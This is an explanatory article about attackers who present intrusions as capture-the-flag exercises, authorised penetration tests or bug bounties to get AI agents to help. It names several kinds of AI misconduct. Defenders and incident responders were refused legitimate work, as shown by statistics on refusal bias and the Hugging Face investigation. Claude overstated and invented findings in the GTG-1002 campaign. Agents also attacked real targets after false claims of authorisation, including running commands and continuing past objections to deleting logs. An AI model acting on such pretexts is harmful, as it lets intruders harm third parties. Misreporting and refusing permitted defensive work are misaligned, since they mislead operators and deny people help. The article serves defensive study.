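# AI agents and attacks presented as security tests: capture-the-flag framings, claimed authorisation and proof of target ownership

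## What separates a security exercise from an attack?

A testing pretext is a false claim that an attack on a computer system is an exercise, research or a test the owner has approved. Attackers now use such claims on AI agents, which are language models that can run tools and commands and act on the results over many steps. An ordinary network scanner runs against any address the user enters, but a language model may refuse, and a plausible explanation of the work can change whether it does. The explanation is hard to check because honest security testers and intruders do much the same things, often with the same tools.

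### How an agent acts on a remote host

An agent consists of a model and the software around it, which engineers call a scaffold or harness. The scaffold turns some of the model's text into commands, runs them and returns the output to the model, which then picks the next command. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) describe an offensive agent as a loop of this kind, in which one or more models select and execute offensive actions against a target.

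Suppose a user gives an agent an address and asks it to find a way in. The agent might first run a command to check which services respond at that address. The command sends a request to the remote host, a computer the agent reaches over a network rather than the one it runs on, and the reply comes back as a few lines of text. The agent uses that text to decide what to try next. It may repeat this process many times before a person looks at the session.

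The model works from the user's instructions and the output of its own commands. That output can include software versions, file names or customer records from the remote host, but it doesn't normally show whether the owner has consented. An address doesn't reveal much either, since it may lead to a practice machine in the same room or to a production system (a live system that serves real users) on another continent.

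### Capture-the-flag exercises and penetration tests

In a capture-the-flag exercise (CTF), a player breaks into a purpose-built target to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The organisers consent to the break-in as long as the player stays on the target. Some CTF targets are on the public internet. In an audit of 54 research papers on offensive agents, Happe and Cito found four whose agents contacted a dedicated CTF or testing system over the public internet. They thought an ethics review might have been appropriate in these cases because an accident could affect unrelated third parties. A target on the public internet may therefore be a legitimate part of an exercise, but attacking it can still put bystanders at risk.

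A penetration test is an attack on a system, carried out with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses. The target is usually real. The standard American guidance is *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It describes "real attacks on real systems and data" and warns that even experienced testers can damage a system or knock it out of service. Most of its advice on planning concerns paperwork.

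The central document in a security exercise is a written plan that sets the scope, which is the list of systems and actions that the authorisation covers. Authorisation here means permission from someone entitled to give it. The plan lists the addresses that testers may attack and, separately, the systems they must leave alone, such as a critical payroll database. It also states which activities are forbidden. If part of the network belongs to another company, that company usually has to consent in writing too. Scarfone and colleagues say in a footnote that, even with a signed list, testers should confirm before they start that every public address on it belongs to the client.

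The parties may sign rules of engagement alongside the plan or in place of it. In the Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Pre-engagement Interactions*, scope defines what the testers will test, and the rules of engagement define how. In the NIST guide, the rules also authorise acts that the organisation's own policies would otherwise prohibit, such as launching attacks to compromise its systems. Testers who want to depart from the rules need specific permission, normally in writing, from the person who signed them or is in charge. If a doubt about scope arises during the test, they are supposed to meet the client's contact to discuss it.

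### Permission lies outside the session

A security exercise and an attack can use the same commands and get the same responses from the server. The difference is whether people agreed to the test, and that agreement is made earlier and somewhere else. For example, someone might try common passwords on the administrator's login page of a hospital's appointment-booking server, find one that works and open a record to prove they have access. This is routine testing if the hospital has signed a plan that names the server and allows those steps, but a crime if the person has no permission. A user can paste a real copy of the agreement or a forgery into an agent's instructions, and the model receives text in both cases.

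In both American and British law, the difference depends on whether access was authorised. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030) makes it an offence to intentionally access a computer "without authorization", or to exceed authorised access, and thereby obtain information from a protected computer. Protected computers include any used in interstate or foreign commerce. The statute defines exceeding authorised access as entering with permission and then obtaining or altering information that one has no right to obtain or alter. A tester with a valid contract can therefore still break the law by going beyond the access it grants. The statute does not define "authorization" itself.

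The UK Parliament's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* defines authorisation more explicitly. Access is unauthorised if the person is not entitled to control access to the program or data and lacks consent from anyone who is. For other acts, including those that impair a computer, consent must come from someone who has responsibility for the computer and is entitled to decide whether the act may be done. The basic offence also requires the person to know at the time that the access is unauthorised. A contractor whose client lied about owning a server may not know this, though the real owner's server has still been broken into. Someone who tells an AI agent the same lie knows the truth about who owns the server. The basic offence consists of causing a computer to perform a function, which on its face would cover setting an agent to work.

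Genuine permission can also fail to convince people at the scene. In 2019 police in Dallas County, Iowa, arrested two penetration testers after a test of the county courthouse. The men had written authorisation from the state's judicial branch, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *County Pays $600,000 To Pentesters It Arrested For Assessing Courthouse Security*. *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) adds that the authorisation covered physical tests at five locations. Diaz (2026), in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*, writes that six law enforcement officials had told the pair they were free to go before the arrest. The testers' lawsuit ended in January 2026, when the defendants agreed to pay $600,000. Two of these accounts come from the testers' side. Still, the men were arrested even though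 officials at the scene could question them in person, and an AI agent usually has less information than those officials had.

### Three false beliefs

Presenting an attack as a security test can give a model any of three false beliefs. Here, "belief" means only that the model acts as though a statement were true. Each belief calls for different evidence, so it helps to distinguish them.

The broadest claim that can make an attack look like an exercise is that nothing in the target environment is real. The servers are supposedly props, the customer names are invented, and no one is worse off if the attack succeeds. A false capture-the-flag (CTF) framing implies all of this. An agent can collect some of the evidence against the claim itself, because production systems tend to hold traces of real people and business. These traces don't settle the matter, since the designers of a good exercise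 will try to imitate them.

Someone who claims to have the owner's permission admits that the target is real. Attackers used this cover story in the espionage campaign they ran through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The question is then whether the test is permitted, and examining the target more closely does little to answer it. A hospital might hire someone to test a server full of real patient records, for example. The answer has to come from the owner or from a record traceable to the owner.

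An agent may also act on the belief that an address belongs to a harmless machine, such as a practice computer on the user's desk. It may be right that people can attack their own equipment but wrong about whose equipment it is reaching. The risk is clearest with a proxied target, which the agent reaches through an intermediary, because the address it sees does not identify the system it acts on. The ownership check in the NIST guide guards against honest mistakes of this kind, and some services now ask customers to prove that they control a domain.

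A true answer to one question can leave another unanswered. If the hospital signed its plan in good faith but a clerk mistyped one digit of the server's address, the permission would be genuine, yet the agent would be about to attack a stranger. A check only for forged permission would miss the error. Proof that the hospital owns the server also would not show that the person instructing the agent works for the hospital.

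### Agents and older tools

Security professionals have argued for decades about who should have tools that can hurt strangers. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) argue in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that agents differ in kind from earlier tools because their scope, target and users are all indeterminate.

Indeterminate scope means that nobody can list in advance what an agent will do. A traditional scanner follows fixed rules and gives much the same output on every run. An agent's actions come from a model whose output varies, and someone may later swap in a more capable model while leaving the rest of the tool unchanged. Safeguards that contained the old combination may not contain the new one. The target is indeterminate because the builder gives the agent an abstract goal and a broad set of tools instead of writing an attack on a particular weakness. Hostile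 instructions hidden in a web page the agent visits could even turn it against a different site. Lack of skill also limits the number of users far less than it once did. Newcomers who skip the training miss the professional ethics that came with it, and may be unable to judge what the agent is doing.

Happe and colleagues accept that each of these properties has a precedent. Fuzzers, programs that bombard software with odd inputs to make it fail, are unpredictable in what they discover, but they need serious infrastructure and their findings do nothing on their own. Running an ordinary network scanner in a power plant could be catastrophic, but few people have access to such a plant. Metasploit, a widely used collection of ready-made attacks, made attacking systems possible for many more people, but its set of attacks stayed curated and the operator chose the target. They argue that in each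 case the remaining limits made up for the missing one, whereas with agents all the limits loosen at once.

This argument is conceptual, and no measurements support its claim about compensation. The Metasploit example is its weakest part, because an operator's control over targeting protects third parties only if the operator is honest. The argument is stronger when it considers the target and user together. A person who could not write an attack can supply an address and a story, and if the agent accepts them, it will work out the rest.

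Requiring human approval of each step does not stop a malicious operator either, because they can simply approve the attack. Happe and colleagues therefore class it as a safety measure, which helps a well-meaning operator prevent accidents, rather than a security measure. Happe and Cito call research prototypes "re-pointable" because anyone who obtains one can aim it at a target that never consented. Of the 54 papers in their audit, 91% described some protection for the experiment itself, such as an isolated test environment. Although 57% acknowledged that the work could be misused, only 15% reported a concrete measure against misuse. The audit covers what the papers report, so researchers may have taken other precautions.

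### Why developers cannot simply block offensive work

A developer could train a model to refuse anything that resembles hacking. Governments tried something similar with export controls. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among states on exports of arms and dual-use goods, added intrusion software to its control lists. Happe and colleagues recount that researchers and large vendors objected that the rule hindered routine work, including sharing vulnerabilities across borders. The United States declined to implement the rule as written, and the participating states later narrowed it.

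A blanket refusal would do more harm now, because defenders get so much from the same abilities. Mozilla counted 423 security fixes in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. It credited 271 fixes in a single release to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills. A model that can find flaws in a defender's own code has much of what it needs to attack a remote host, though the two tasks differ.

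Developers also need models to attempt attacks to measure their capabilities. CTFs are a routine way to do this, and larger simulations serve the same purpose. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, reported that Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Happe and colleagues read the European Union's AI Act as implying that providers must evaluate models' cyber capabilities before release. So when an agent is told that its target is a CTF, this is often true, and a model that refused all such work would look less capable than it is.

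Refusals can hinder defenders while they are responding to a break-in. During a capability evaluation, an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face wanted to use Anthropic's Opus model to investigate. According to Happe and colleagues, the model refused because of its cybersecurity safeguards, and Hugging Face turned to an open-weight model, which users can download and run themselves.

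A larger sample suggests that this was not due to chance. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) draws on 2,390 real examples from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US contest in which student teams defend networks. Models refused defensive requests that contained security-sensitive keywords 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with the same meaning. They refused 43.8% of requests for help with system hardening (closing off weaknesses before an attacker finds them) and 34.3% of those for malware analysis. Refusals went up when users stated outright that they had authority to do the work, even though the students did have it. The paper's explanation is that models respond to how closely a request resembles harmful content, without reasoning about intent or authorisation, and the keyword comparison supports this.

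## How have attackers used testing pretexts in real operations?

Most public evidence on testing pretexts comes from Google and Anthropic, which can see at least some of what attackers type into their models. Outside researchers added two large cases in 2026 after finding attackers' conversations with AI agents. In some cases the model only gave advice that a person then had to act on. In others the model ran commands on the victim's systems, so one accepted pretext could lead to hours of intrusion before anyone checked its work.

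### Advice from Gemini

The clearest case of a pretext changing a model's answer involves Google's Gemini. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), a November report from Google's threat-intelligence group, describes an attacker linked to China who asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a compromised system. Gemini declined to give a detailed answer on safety grounds. When the attacker then claimed to be taking part in a CTF, Gemini supplied information that could help someone exploit the system.

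The attacker appears to have learned from this exchange. They used the same story in later requests about phishing, exploiting particular software and email services, and web shells (small programs that let an intruder send commands to a server).

This is useful evidence because the same person asked for similar help before and after making the claim. But it's a single exchange, and models can answer the same question differently. Google doesn't report whether asking again without the claim would have worked, and it doesn't link Gemini's answers to a later breach.

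An Iranian state-sponsored group, known as TEMP.Zagros or MuddyWater, used other cover stories while researching custom malware. When Gemini refused some of the group's requests, members posed as students finishing a university project or as people writing a paper on cybersecurity. Google does not say which of these stories got Gemini to answer a request it had first refused. The group also revealed the address of its control server and an encryption key when it asked for help with a script that contained them, and Google used this information to disrupt the wider campaign.

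Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind both sets of requests. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, then used the findings to strengthen Gemini and the separate classifiers that detect misuse. Google says these changes help Gemini refuse such requests, but it published no refusal rates from before and after them. It also acknowledged that the attacker's CTF questions would have been harmless if a real player had asked them. Blocking every question that mentions a CTF would therefore have stopped this attacker but also blocked honest players.

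The February 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes a related case. According to Tom's Hardware, an attacker based in China had Gemini act as a security expert and invented a scenario in which it would analyse vulnerabilities and draw up penetration-testing plans for potential targets. In one instance the attacker was trying out software that connects a model to hacking tools. This brought the work closer to carrying out an attack, although the attacker still wanted analysis and plans from Gemini.

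### The GTG-1002 campaign

Eight days after Google's November 2025 report, Anthropic disclosed a campaign in which Claude did most of the hacking. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

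The operators chose the targets and built a framework that passed work to several instances of Claude. Anthropic had trained Claude to avoid harmful behaviour, so they also needed a cover story. They said that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that Claude was helping with defensive tests. In a shorter account published under the same title, Anthropic says instead that the operators told Claude it was an employee of such a firm. Both versions relied on a claim of permission, so the operators did not need to convince Claude that the targets were fake.

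Anthropic calls this role-play "the key" to getting Claude to take part, but the operators' framework also split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, such as scanning a system or checking whether a password worked. The instance of Claude carrying out each task did not see the larger plan. It may have helped because it accepted the story, because the task looked innocent, or both. Anthropic reports no comparison that would separate these explanations, so it is unclear how much the pretext achieved by itself.

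The operators relied overwhelmingly on open-source penetration-testing software, including network scanners and password crackers, and wrote little malware of their own, so their tools would not have revealed them as attackers either.

Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, based on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the pattern of activity. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing an attack and using it to get in, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude worked through a stolen database for two to six hours, while the human part took five to twenty minutes.

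These figures measure labour and understate how much control people kept. The operators decided when to move from looking at a system to attacking it, whether to use stolen credentials to go deeper, and which data to take. Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. Its summary originally gave the peak speed as thousands of requests per second, but a day later it corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

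Claude frequently overstated its findings to the operators and sometimes made them up. For example, it reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic describes as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. That obstacle did not prevent the confirmed breaches, and models have become considerably more capable since the campaign.

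The attack's sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days the company mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations. It later improved its cyber classifiers and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. The pretext had therefore worked long enough to get the campaign under way, and a pattern across many requests exposed it. Anthropic does not say how long the group had been active before detection.

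### Missing technical evidence

Security commentators criticised Anthropic's report because it contained no indicators of compromise. These are traces of an attack, such as network addresses, malicious domain names and file fingerprints, that defenders can look for in their own records. Threat reports often include pages of them. Without them, other companies could not use the report to check whether GTG-1002 had attacked them, and outside researchers could not compare the group's infrastructure with that of known hackers.

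Anthropic wrote in the report that it had notified authorities and industry partners and shared information with affected organisations where appropriate. Some people outside the company may have been able to check parts of the account privately. Its next major report on cyber misuse, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published indicators for several cases, though Anthropic does not present this as an answer to the earlier criticism.

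The criticism is fair about the attack itself, but indicators would have revealed little about the pretext. A list of addresses might help confirm that an intrusion happened and who was behind it, but an outsider would need the transcripts to learn what the operators told Claude and how it responded. Anthropic has reason to be careful with the transcripts, since a full one would show other attackers which story had worked.

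### Conversations that outsiders recovered

Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) describes an attacker who had extensive conversations with Claude about breaking into Mexican government systems. The attacker claimed to be pursuing a bug bounty, a reward that an organisation offers to people who find flaws in its systems, and wanted Claude to carry out a penetration test of the federal tax authority. Researchers at the security company Gambit found the conversations while looking for signs of hacking activity online.

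A bug bounty is a convenient pretext for an attacker. A hired penetration tester should have a signed plan, but many bounty programmes are open to anyone who follows the published rules. An honest participant may have no personal agreement to show, so not having one doesn't show that someone is lying.

According to the researchers' account in the AI Incident Database, Claude first warned the user about malicious intent, but eventually complied and executed thousands of commands on government networks. SC Media reports that Claude also flagged requests to delete logs and command histories, and that the attacker got past its objections by again presenting the work as authorised security research. Deleting logs fits poorly with a bug bounty, whose purpose is to tell the owner about flaws.

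Persistence probably helped too. An Anthropic representative said that the attacker kept trying until they got past Claude's guardrails, and that Claude still refused some demands after the campaign had started. Anthropic banned the accounts involved and said that Claude Opus 4.6, then one of its newest models, included probes that could disrupt this kind of misuse.

The scale of the theft is in dispute. Gambit reported that the attacker used 20 security flaws to steal nearly 195 million taxpayer records, along with voter lists, civil registry files and the credentials of government employees. Mexico's tax authority and its national electoral institute dismissed the reported breach. Anthropic's investigation and account bans support the claim that someone misused Claude, but they don't establish how much data the attacker took.

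The other set of conversations came from a hacked server. Its owner was a friend of researchers at OALABS (Open Analysis), who describe the discovery in *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*. An intruder had been using the server to attack other systems, and the friend copied the intruder's working directory before cleaning up. The intruder had run Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on the server itself. Their full session logs were still there, including the attacker's prompts, the tools the agents used and the models' written reasoning.

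Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that the logs covered more than 1,000 sessions and breaches of 14 companies. According to HEAL Security's *Hackers Using Claude and OpenAI's Codex for Exploitation, and Data Exfiltration Activities*, the attacker often disguised the intrusions as authorised red-team work, in which testers imitate real attackers with the organisation's consent. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft* also describes tasks that looked like authorised penetration testing. Claude did most of the work and Codex did a smaller part.

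OALABS found that the attacker got past most of the agents' guardrails easily and needed little skill. Many of the instructions were vague, and Claude filled in the rest by researching exposed services, identifying possible weaknesses and writing code to exploit them. This is probably the best public evidence that an agent can supply expertise its user lacks. It is less clear how much the pretext mattered. If vague instructions were often enough, Claude may have given some of its help without much persuasion.

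### The threat reports of 2026

Google's later reports describe attackers moving from asking questions to running automated systems. The May 2026 edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes what the company believes is the first zero-day exploit developed with AI. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker has not yet had a chance to fix.

The September edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), subtitled *From Prompting to Autonomy*, covered attacks that needed less human direction. Mitchell (2026) describes one of its main cases in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*. In less than six hours, attackers who had compromised a cloud system used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a large-scale campaign to collect credentials. The AI system did the scanning and fixed its own technical problems with little manual input. In another case,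 a Chinese-linked espionage group asked Gemini to help design an automated penetration-testing framework.

That request shows why testing vocabulary is weak evidence of a lie. "Penetration-testing framework" is an accurate name for this type of software, whoever intends to use it. The espionage group might have obtained help by describing the product truthfully and leaving out what it was for. Mitchell mentions no false claim of permission in this case or in the credential campaign.

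Google published the most recent edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) on 16 November. It describes attackers moving beyond basic prompting to autonomous frameworks in which several agents work together. Matthews (2026) reports in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that Google's researchers had found an exposed server with a system called exploit_agent. The system studied software updates to work out which flaws they fixed, then created attacks on computers that had not yet installed the updates. The server also held data stolen from victims. Google did not disclose how many organisations the operator had successfully attacked.

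According to the same report, someone scanned organisations across Asia with a tool based on PentAGI, a publicly available framework for penetration testing. An operator running a tool like this may not need to invent a new pretext for each target. But the use of a testing tool in an attack doesn't show that the operator deceived a model, and Matthews doesn't say what the models in these systems were told.

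None of the case studies in Anthropic's September 2026 report includes what the attackers told Claude about authorisation either. The report covers cyber operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says the way of working it had documented in GTG-1002 had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including state services, criminal groups and individuals. This is evidence that agent-run attacks have spread, but it doesn't show whether the security-firm story spread with them.

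Anthropic's cases nonetheless show how closely an attacker can resemble a tester. A Russian-speaking criminal kept a scope file for each target, much as a professional tester would, and ran an open-source penetration-testing platform against production systems. Two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group were computing undergraduates. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive security role at another. If either student had described their background to a model, much of the description would have been true.

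In another case, an attacker linked to the criminal collective ShinyHunters claimed to have received legitimate bug-bounty payments of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, proof of those payments would have been genuine, but it would not have shown that the companies had authorised any later intrusion.

### What case reports leave out

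Threat reports mostly describe attackers who got far enough to be notable, so an attacker who tries a CTF story, is refused and gives up is unlikely to appear in one. Anthropic describes the cases in its September 2026 report as the most notable and novel activity it has identified, and says they "aren't typical misuse". Such cases can show that an attack is possible, but not how often a model refuses these attackers. The OALABS logs are a partial exception because full session logs include an attacker's failures as well as successes, but they come from one attacker, who had already breached 14 companies.

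Successful attackers can be missing from the record as well. A developer can report only the misuse it detects on its own service, and Anthropic notes that it can see only how Claude is used. If someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer has no conversation to find. Gambit and OALABS learned about their cases because the attackers left records where other people could get them, which a more careful attacker might not have done.

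The reports also don't show what share of testing claims are false. Suppose 10,000 people tell a model in one month that they are working on a CTF, and 20 of them are lying. A threat report might describe two of the 20. Readers would learn that attackers sometimes use the claim, but nothing about the 9,980 honest users or what happened to the other 18 liars. A developer needs that information to judge whether a stricter response to CTF claims would do more good than harm.

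It is harder still to know what an attacker would have managed without the model. In its September report, Anthropic tries to judge each operation's "uplift", the additional harm an attacker caused by using AI, from the operation's speed, scale and depth. It concludes that individuals and small groups ran campaigns that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. The investigators saw the activity, so their judgement is informed, but they had no comparable group of attackers working without AI to check it against.

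How much harm the model added probably differs a great deal between cases. GTG-1002 was a well-resourced group using familiar tools, and it could presumably have carried out some of its intrusions with human staff. Claude may mainly have let it attack more organisations at once. The attacker in the OALABS case seems to have depended on Claude for basic expertise, so the same 14 breaches seem less likely without an agent. None of the operations in Anthropic's September report relied on an entirely new technique, and in several of the most serious a person directed every step. The share of the work a model did is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it added.

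Even with a good estimate of the model's contribution, we would not know how much the pretext contributed. The GTG-1002 operators combined their story with splitting up tasks, and the attacker in the Mexican case used several stories and kept trying. Attackers have no reason to repeat each request without the false claim to see whether the model would have helped anyway, but researchers can make that comparison in refusal experiments.

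## Do models check claimed authorisation or whose system they are testing?

In the experiments published so far, models respond mostly to the wording of a request and the address it names, and seldom refuse because of what they find when they inspect the target. The most direct evidence comes from *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* by Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan AI and Carnegie Mellon University. It has 29 web-security challenges at three levels of realism, all involving government, healthcare, power or transport.

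### Dummy targets and realistic ones

At the easiest level, agents faced 20 bare dummy websites, each with one obvious flaw. At the middle level, the researchers put the same 20 flaws in detailed pages that they had blended into real websites. The other nine challenges concerned features of unmodified live sites, where agents were allowed only to gather information and plan a test, not actively exploit the sites.

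Jones and colleagues ran every challenge five times with each of eight models. They chose models from US companies because the challenges involved American infrastructure. All eight ran in Codex, with nobody approving individual steps.

In one test the dummy sites appeared under the addresses of real organisations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max refused every time, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite refused 99% of the time. GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 cited the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and said the address belonged to a real production website. No real website was at risk, and the agents might have discovered this by examining the page.

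Jones and colleagues treat these refusals as mistakes, since a developer may have good reason to run a practice copy of a site under the site's own name. But it would be odd to blame a model too much for caution here. Few people who ask an agent to attack a hospital's address are running a practice copy there, and an agent that can't or won't check whether they are is safer refusing.

The benchmark combines skill and willingness in a utility score:

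U = P × (1 − R)

P is proficiency, the share of the 20 dummy sites that an agent successfully attacks when they appear under a local address. R is the share it refuses to attack when the same sites appear under real addresses. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a utility of 74% and refused 13% of the time, which implies a proficiency of about 85% (0.74 / 0.87). Claude Opus 4.5 had a utility of only 13% and refused 85% of the time, which implies a proficiency of about 87% (0.13 / 0.15). The two models were about equally skilled, and nearly all of the gap in utility came from refusals.

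A high score doesn't show good judgement, because an agent that attacks any target it is given loses no points for failing to check it. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this. They attribute Gemini 3.1 Pro's score to a general reluctance to refuse offensive security work, which they consider a risk.

The pattern reversed when the targets became realistic. Six of the eight models refused at most 5% of the time, even though the real sites now appeared under their real addresses. Sonnet 4.5, which had refused every dummy target, refused none of the realistic ones. GPT-5.2 had the highest refusal rate, at 62%, followed by GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which refused in 21 of 100 runs.

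Jones and colleagues wanted agents to examine the target, recognise that it was real and sensitive, and then refuse. Agents refused after looking at the target in only 18 of the 800 runs at this level, and 13 of those refusals came from GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 also refused 49 times without looking, and since the sites were real, those refusals protected them just as well. Even so, agents went ahead in nearly nine out of ten runs.

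Realism alone probably doesn't explain the reversal, because the instructions seem to have changed too. When the researchers asked models why they had complied, the most common reasons included explicit authorisation and the stated scope. Jones and colleagues conclude that including a scope and rules of engagement in the instructions played a large part in getting models to cooperate. But they report no comparison in which only those terms changed, so the size of the effect is unknown.

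The models' explanations are also poor evidence of what caused their behaviour. For the live sites, 69% of the explanations mentioned a defensive purpose, although the instructions had not given one. The models presumably came up with this justification afterwards.

On the live sites, six models never refused, GPT-5.2 refused 13% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron Super 120B refused 4%. The agents had only been asked to study a public website and write a plan, which is a much smaller step than attacking it. Jones and colleagues think this largely explains the low refusal rates.

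### Real sites at local addresses

A model can misjudge a target even after looking at it. The researchers cut each transcript off just after the agent had loaded the target's first page, then asked the model whether the site looked like a production system or a test environment. When the target was a real site proxied so that it appeared to be on a local machine, the models recognised it as production in only 0 to 15% of cases.

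| Model | Refused dummy at real address | Refused realistic target at real address | Recognised production at real address | Recognised production at local address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 62% | 82% | 15% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 100% | 21% | 98% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 0% | 85% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 74% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 5% or less | 25% | 0% |
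| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 0% | 61% | 0% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 99% | 5% or less | 73% | 0% |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% | 5% or less | 35% | 2% |

Whether Opus 4.5 recognised a production site depended mostly on the address. It did so 85% of the time under the site's real address and 2% of the time under a local one. The model was asked after loading a single page, and an agent that explored further might have noticed more. But an agent that has already decided it is on a practice machine has little reason to keep checking.

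Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the realistic targets correctly when asked, but neither refused to attack any of them. They may have considered whether the targets were real only because someone asked. If so, developers might be able to train agents to raise the question themselves while they work. But if an agent notices that a site is real and attacks it anyway, better recognition won't help much.

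Models may also carry habits learned in exercises over to real targets, without anyone telling them a false story. After finding a flaw, the Gemini models often went on to search for a flag, even on sites that were supposed to be in production. Jones and colleagues attribute this to the models being so used to CTFs.

### Defenders who said they had permission

The competition study *Defensive Refusal Bias*, by researchers at the AI company Scale AI, seems at first to show the opposite, because refusals were more common when authorisation was stated. It examined single questions that students had put to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. All three models date from 2024, so the results are best read as a record of older models.

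The models refused 12.2% of the 2,390 requests. They refused 21.8% of those that mentioned authorisation or a similar sign of legitimate work, and 11.6% of the rest. Students may have been more likely to mention their authority when asking for something that sounded dangerous. The researchers tried to account for this by removing the claim from requests while keeping the technical content, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7%.

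That is better evidence than the raw comparison, but it has gaps. The paper doesn't report how often the models would have refused the original wording on a second try, so some of the drop could be chance. In the one example it prints, the rewriting changed other words as well. The published rates also imply that only about 140 of the 2,390 requests contained an authorisation signal.

The paper's most striking result is that models refused 50% of requests that combined an authorisation signal with a word such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 28.7% of requests that had such a word but no signal. The published rates suggest that the 50% figure is based on even less evidence, about ten requests.

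The results are also uncertain because software identified claims of authorisation by looking for set phrases, some as loose as "our network", and identified refusals in a similar way. In a check of 200 responses, the software classified 50% as refusals, while human reviewers classified 35%. The true refusal rates are therefore probably lower than the published ones, although the comparison between groups may still be valid.

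The researchers also trained simple classifiers to predict which requests a model would refuse, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning scored 0.83, while one that used only the offensive vocabulary and authorisation phrases scored 0.57. The claim of authority therefore seems to have had a modest effect on refusals, smaller than the effect of the request's general resemblance to something harmful.

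Hugging Face ran into the same problem when it investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agent in July 2026. Its investigators had to submit many real attack commands from more than 17,000 recorded events, and the hosted models' guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable and Opus both blocked the work.

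This was a clearer case of over-refusal than most, since the investigators were reading their own logs and had no intention of attacking anything, so proof that they owned a target would have been irrelevant. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which did the job in hours. Using it also kept stolen credentials from leaving the company's own systems. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, but advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident.

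### Why the two studies seem to conflict

Claims of authority went with more refusals in the Scale AI study, but agents in the study by Jones and colleagues cited authority as a reason to go ahead. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because only the Scale AI study measured what happened when a claim was removed, while Jones and colleagues recorded the reasons models gave.

The settings also differed. A student in the competition typed one question and got one answer, so the model had only that message to judge by. An agent receives a task, tools and a stream of results, and it may be well into the work before anything looks doubtful. The newer models may also have been trained on much more security work than the 2024 ones, although neither study tests this.

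The claims differed in form. A student might mention the blue team, the defending side in a competition, in the middle of a question, which can resemble the excuses people use to talk a model out of a refusal. The agents' instructions looked more like those for a professional security test, with a scope and rules. A model that has learned from real testing documents may treat that format as a sign of legitimate work.

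Agents still reject some unsupported claims of authorisation. In one exchange that Jones and colleagues describe, Claude Code refused to help someone who claimed to be a security engineer at a well-known website, because it could not verify that the owner had given permission. It would presumably have refused a real engineer at the same organisation too.

The 2024 models answered 78% of the requests that mentioned authorisation. Neither group of models checked the claim. They reacted to it as text, and small changes in wording can change the result. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three frontier models refused a request, then complied with another that asked for exactly the same actions and differed only in its introduction.

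### Looking before deciding

Jones and colleagues propose that agents should inspect a target before deciding whether to attack it. The agent would gather ordinary evidence, such as the site's security certificate and page content, work out what kind of system it is, and weigh that against what the user said.

This would help with honest mistakes. A developer with a practice copy would be less likely to get a pointless refusal, and a tester who had mistyped an address might find out before doing any damage. It could also expose a careless lie that an attack was an exercise.

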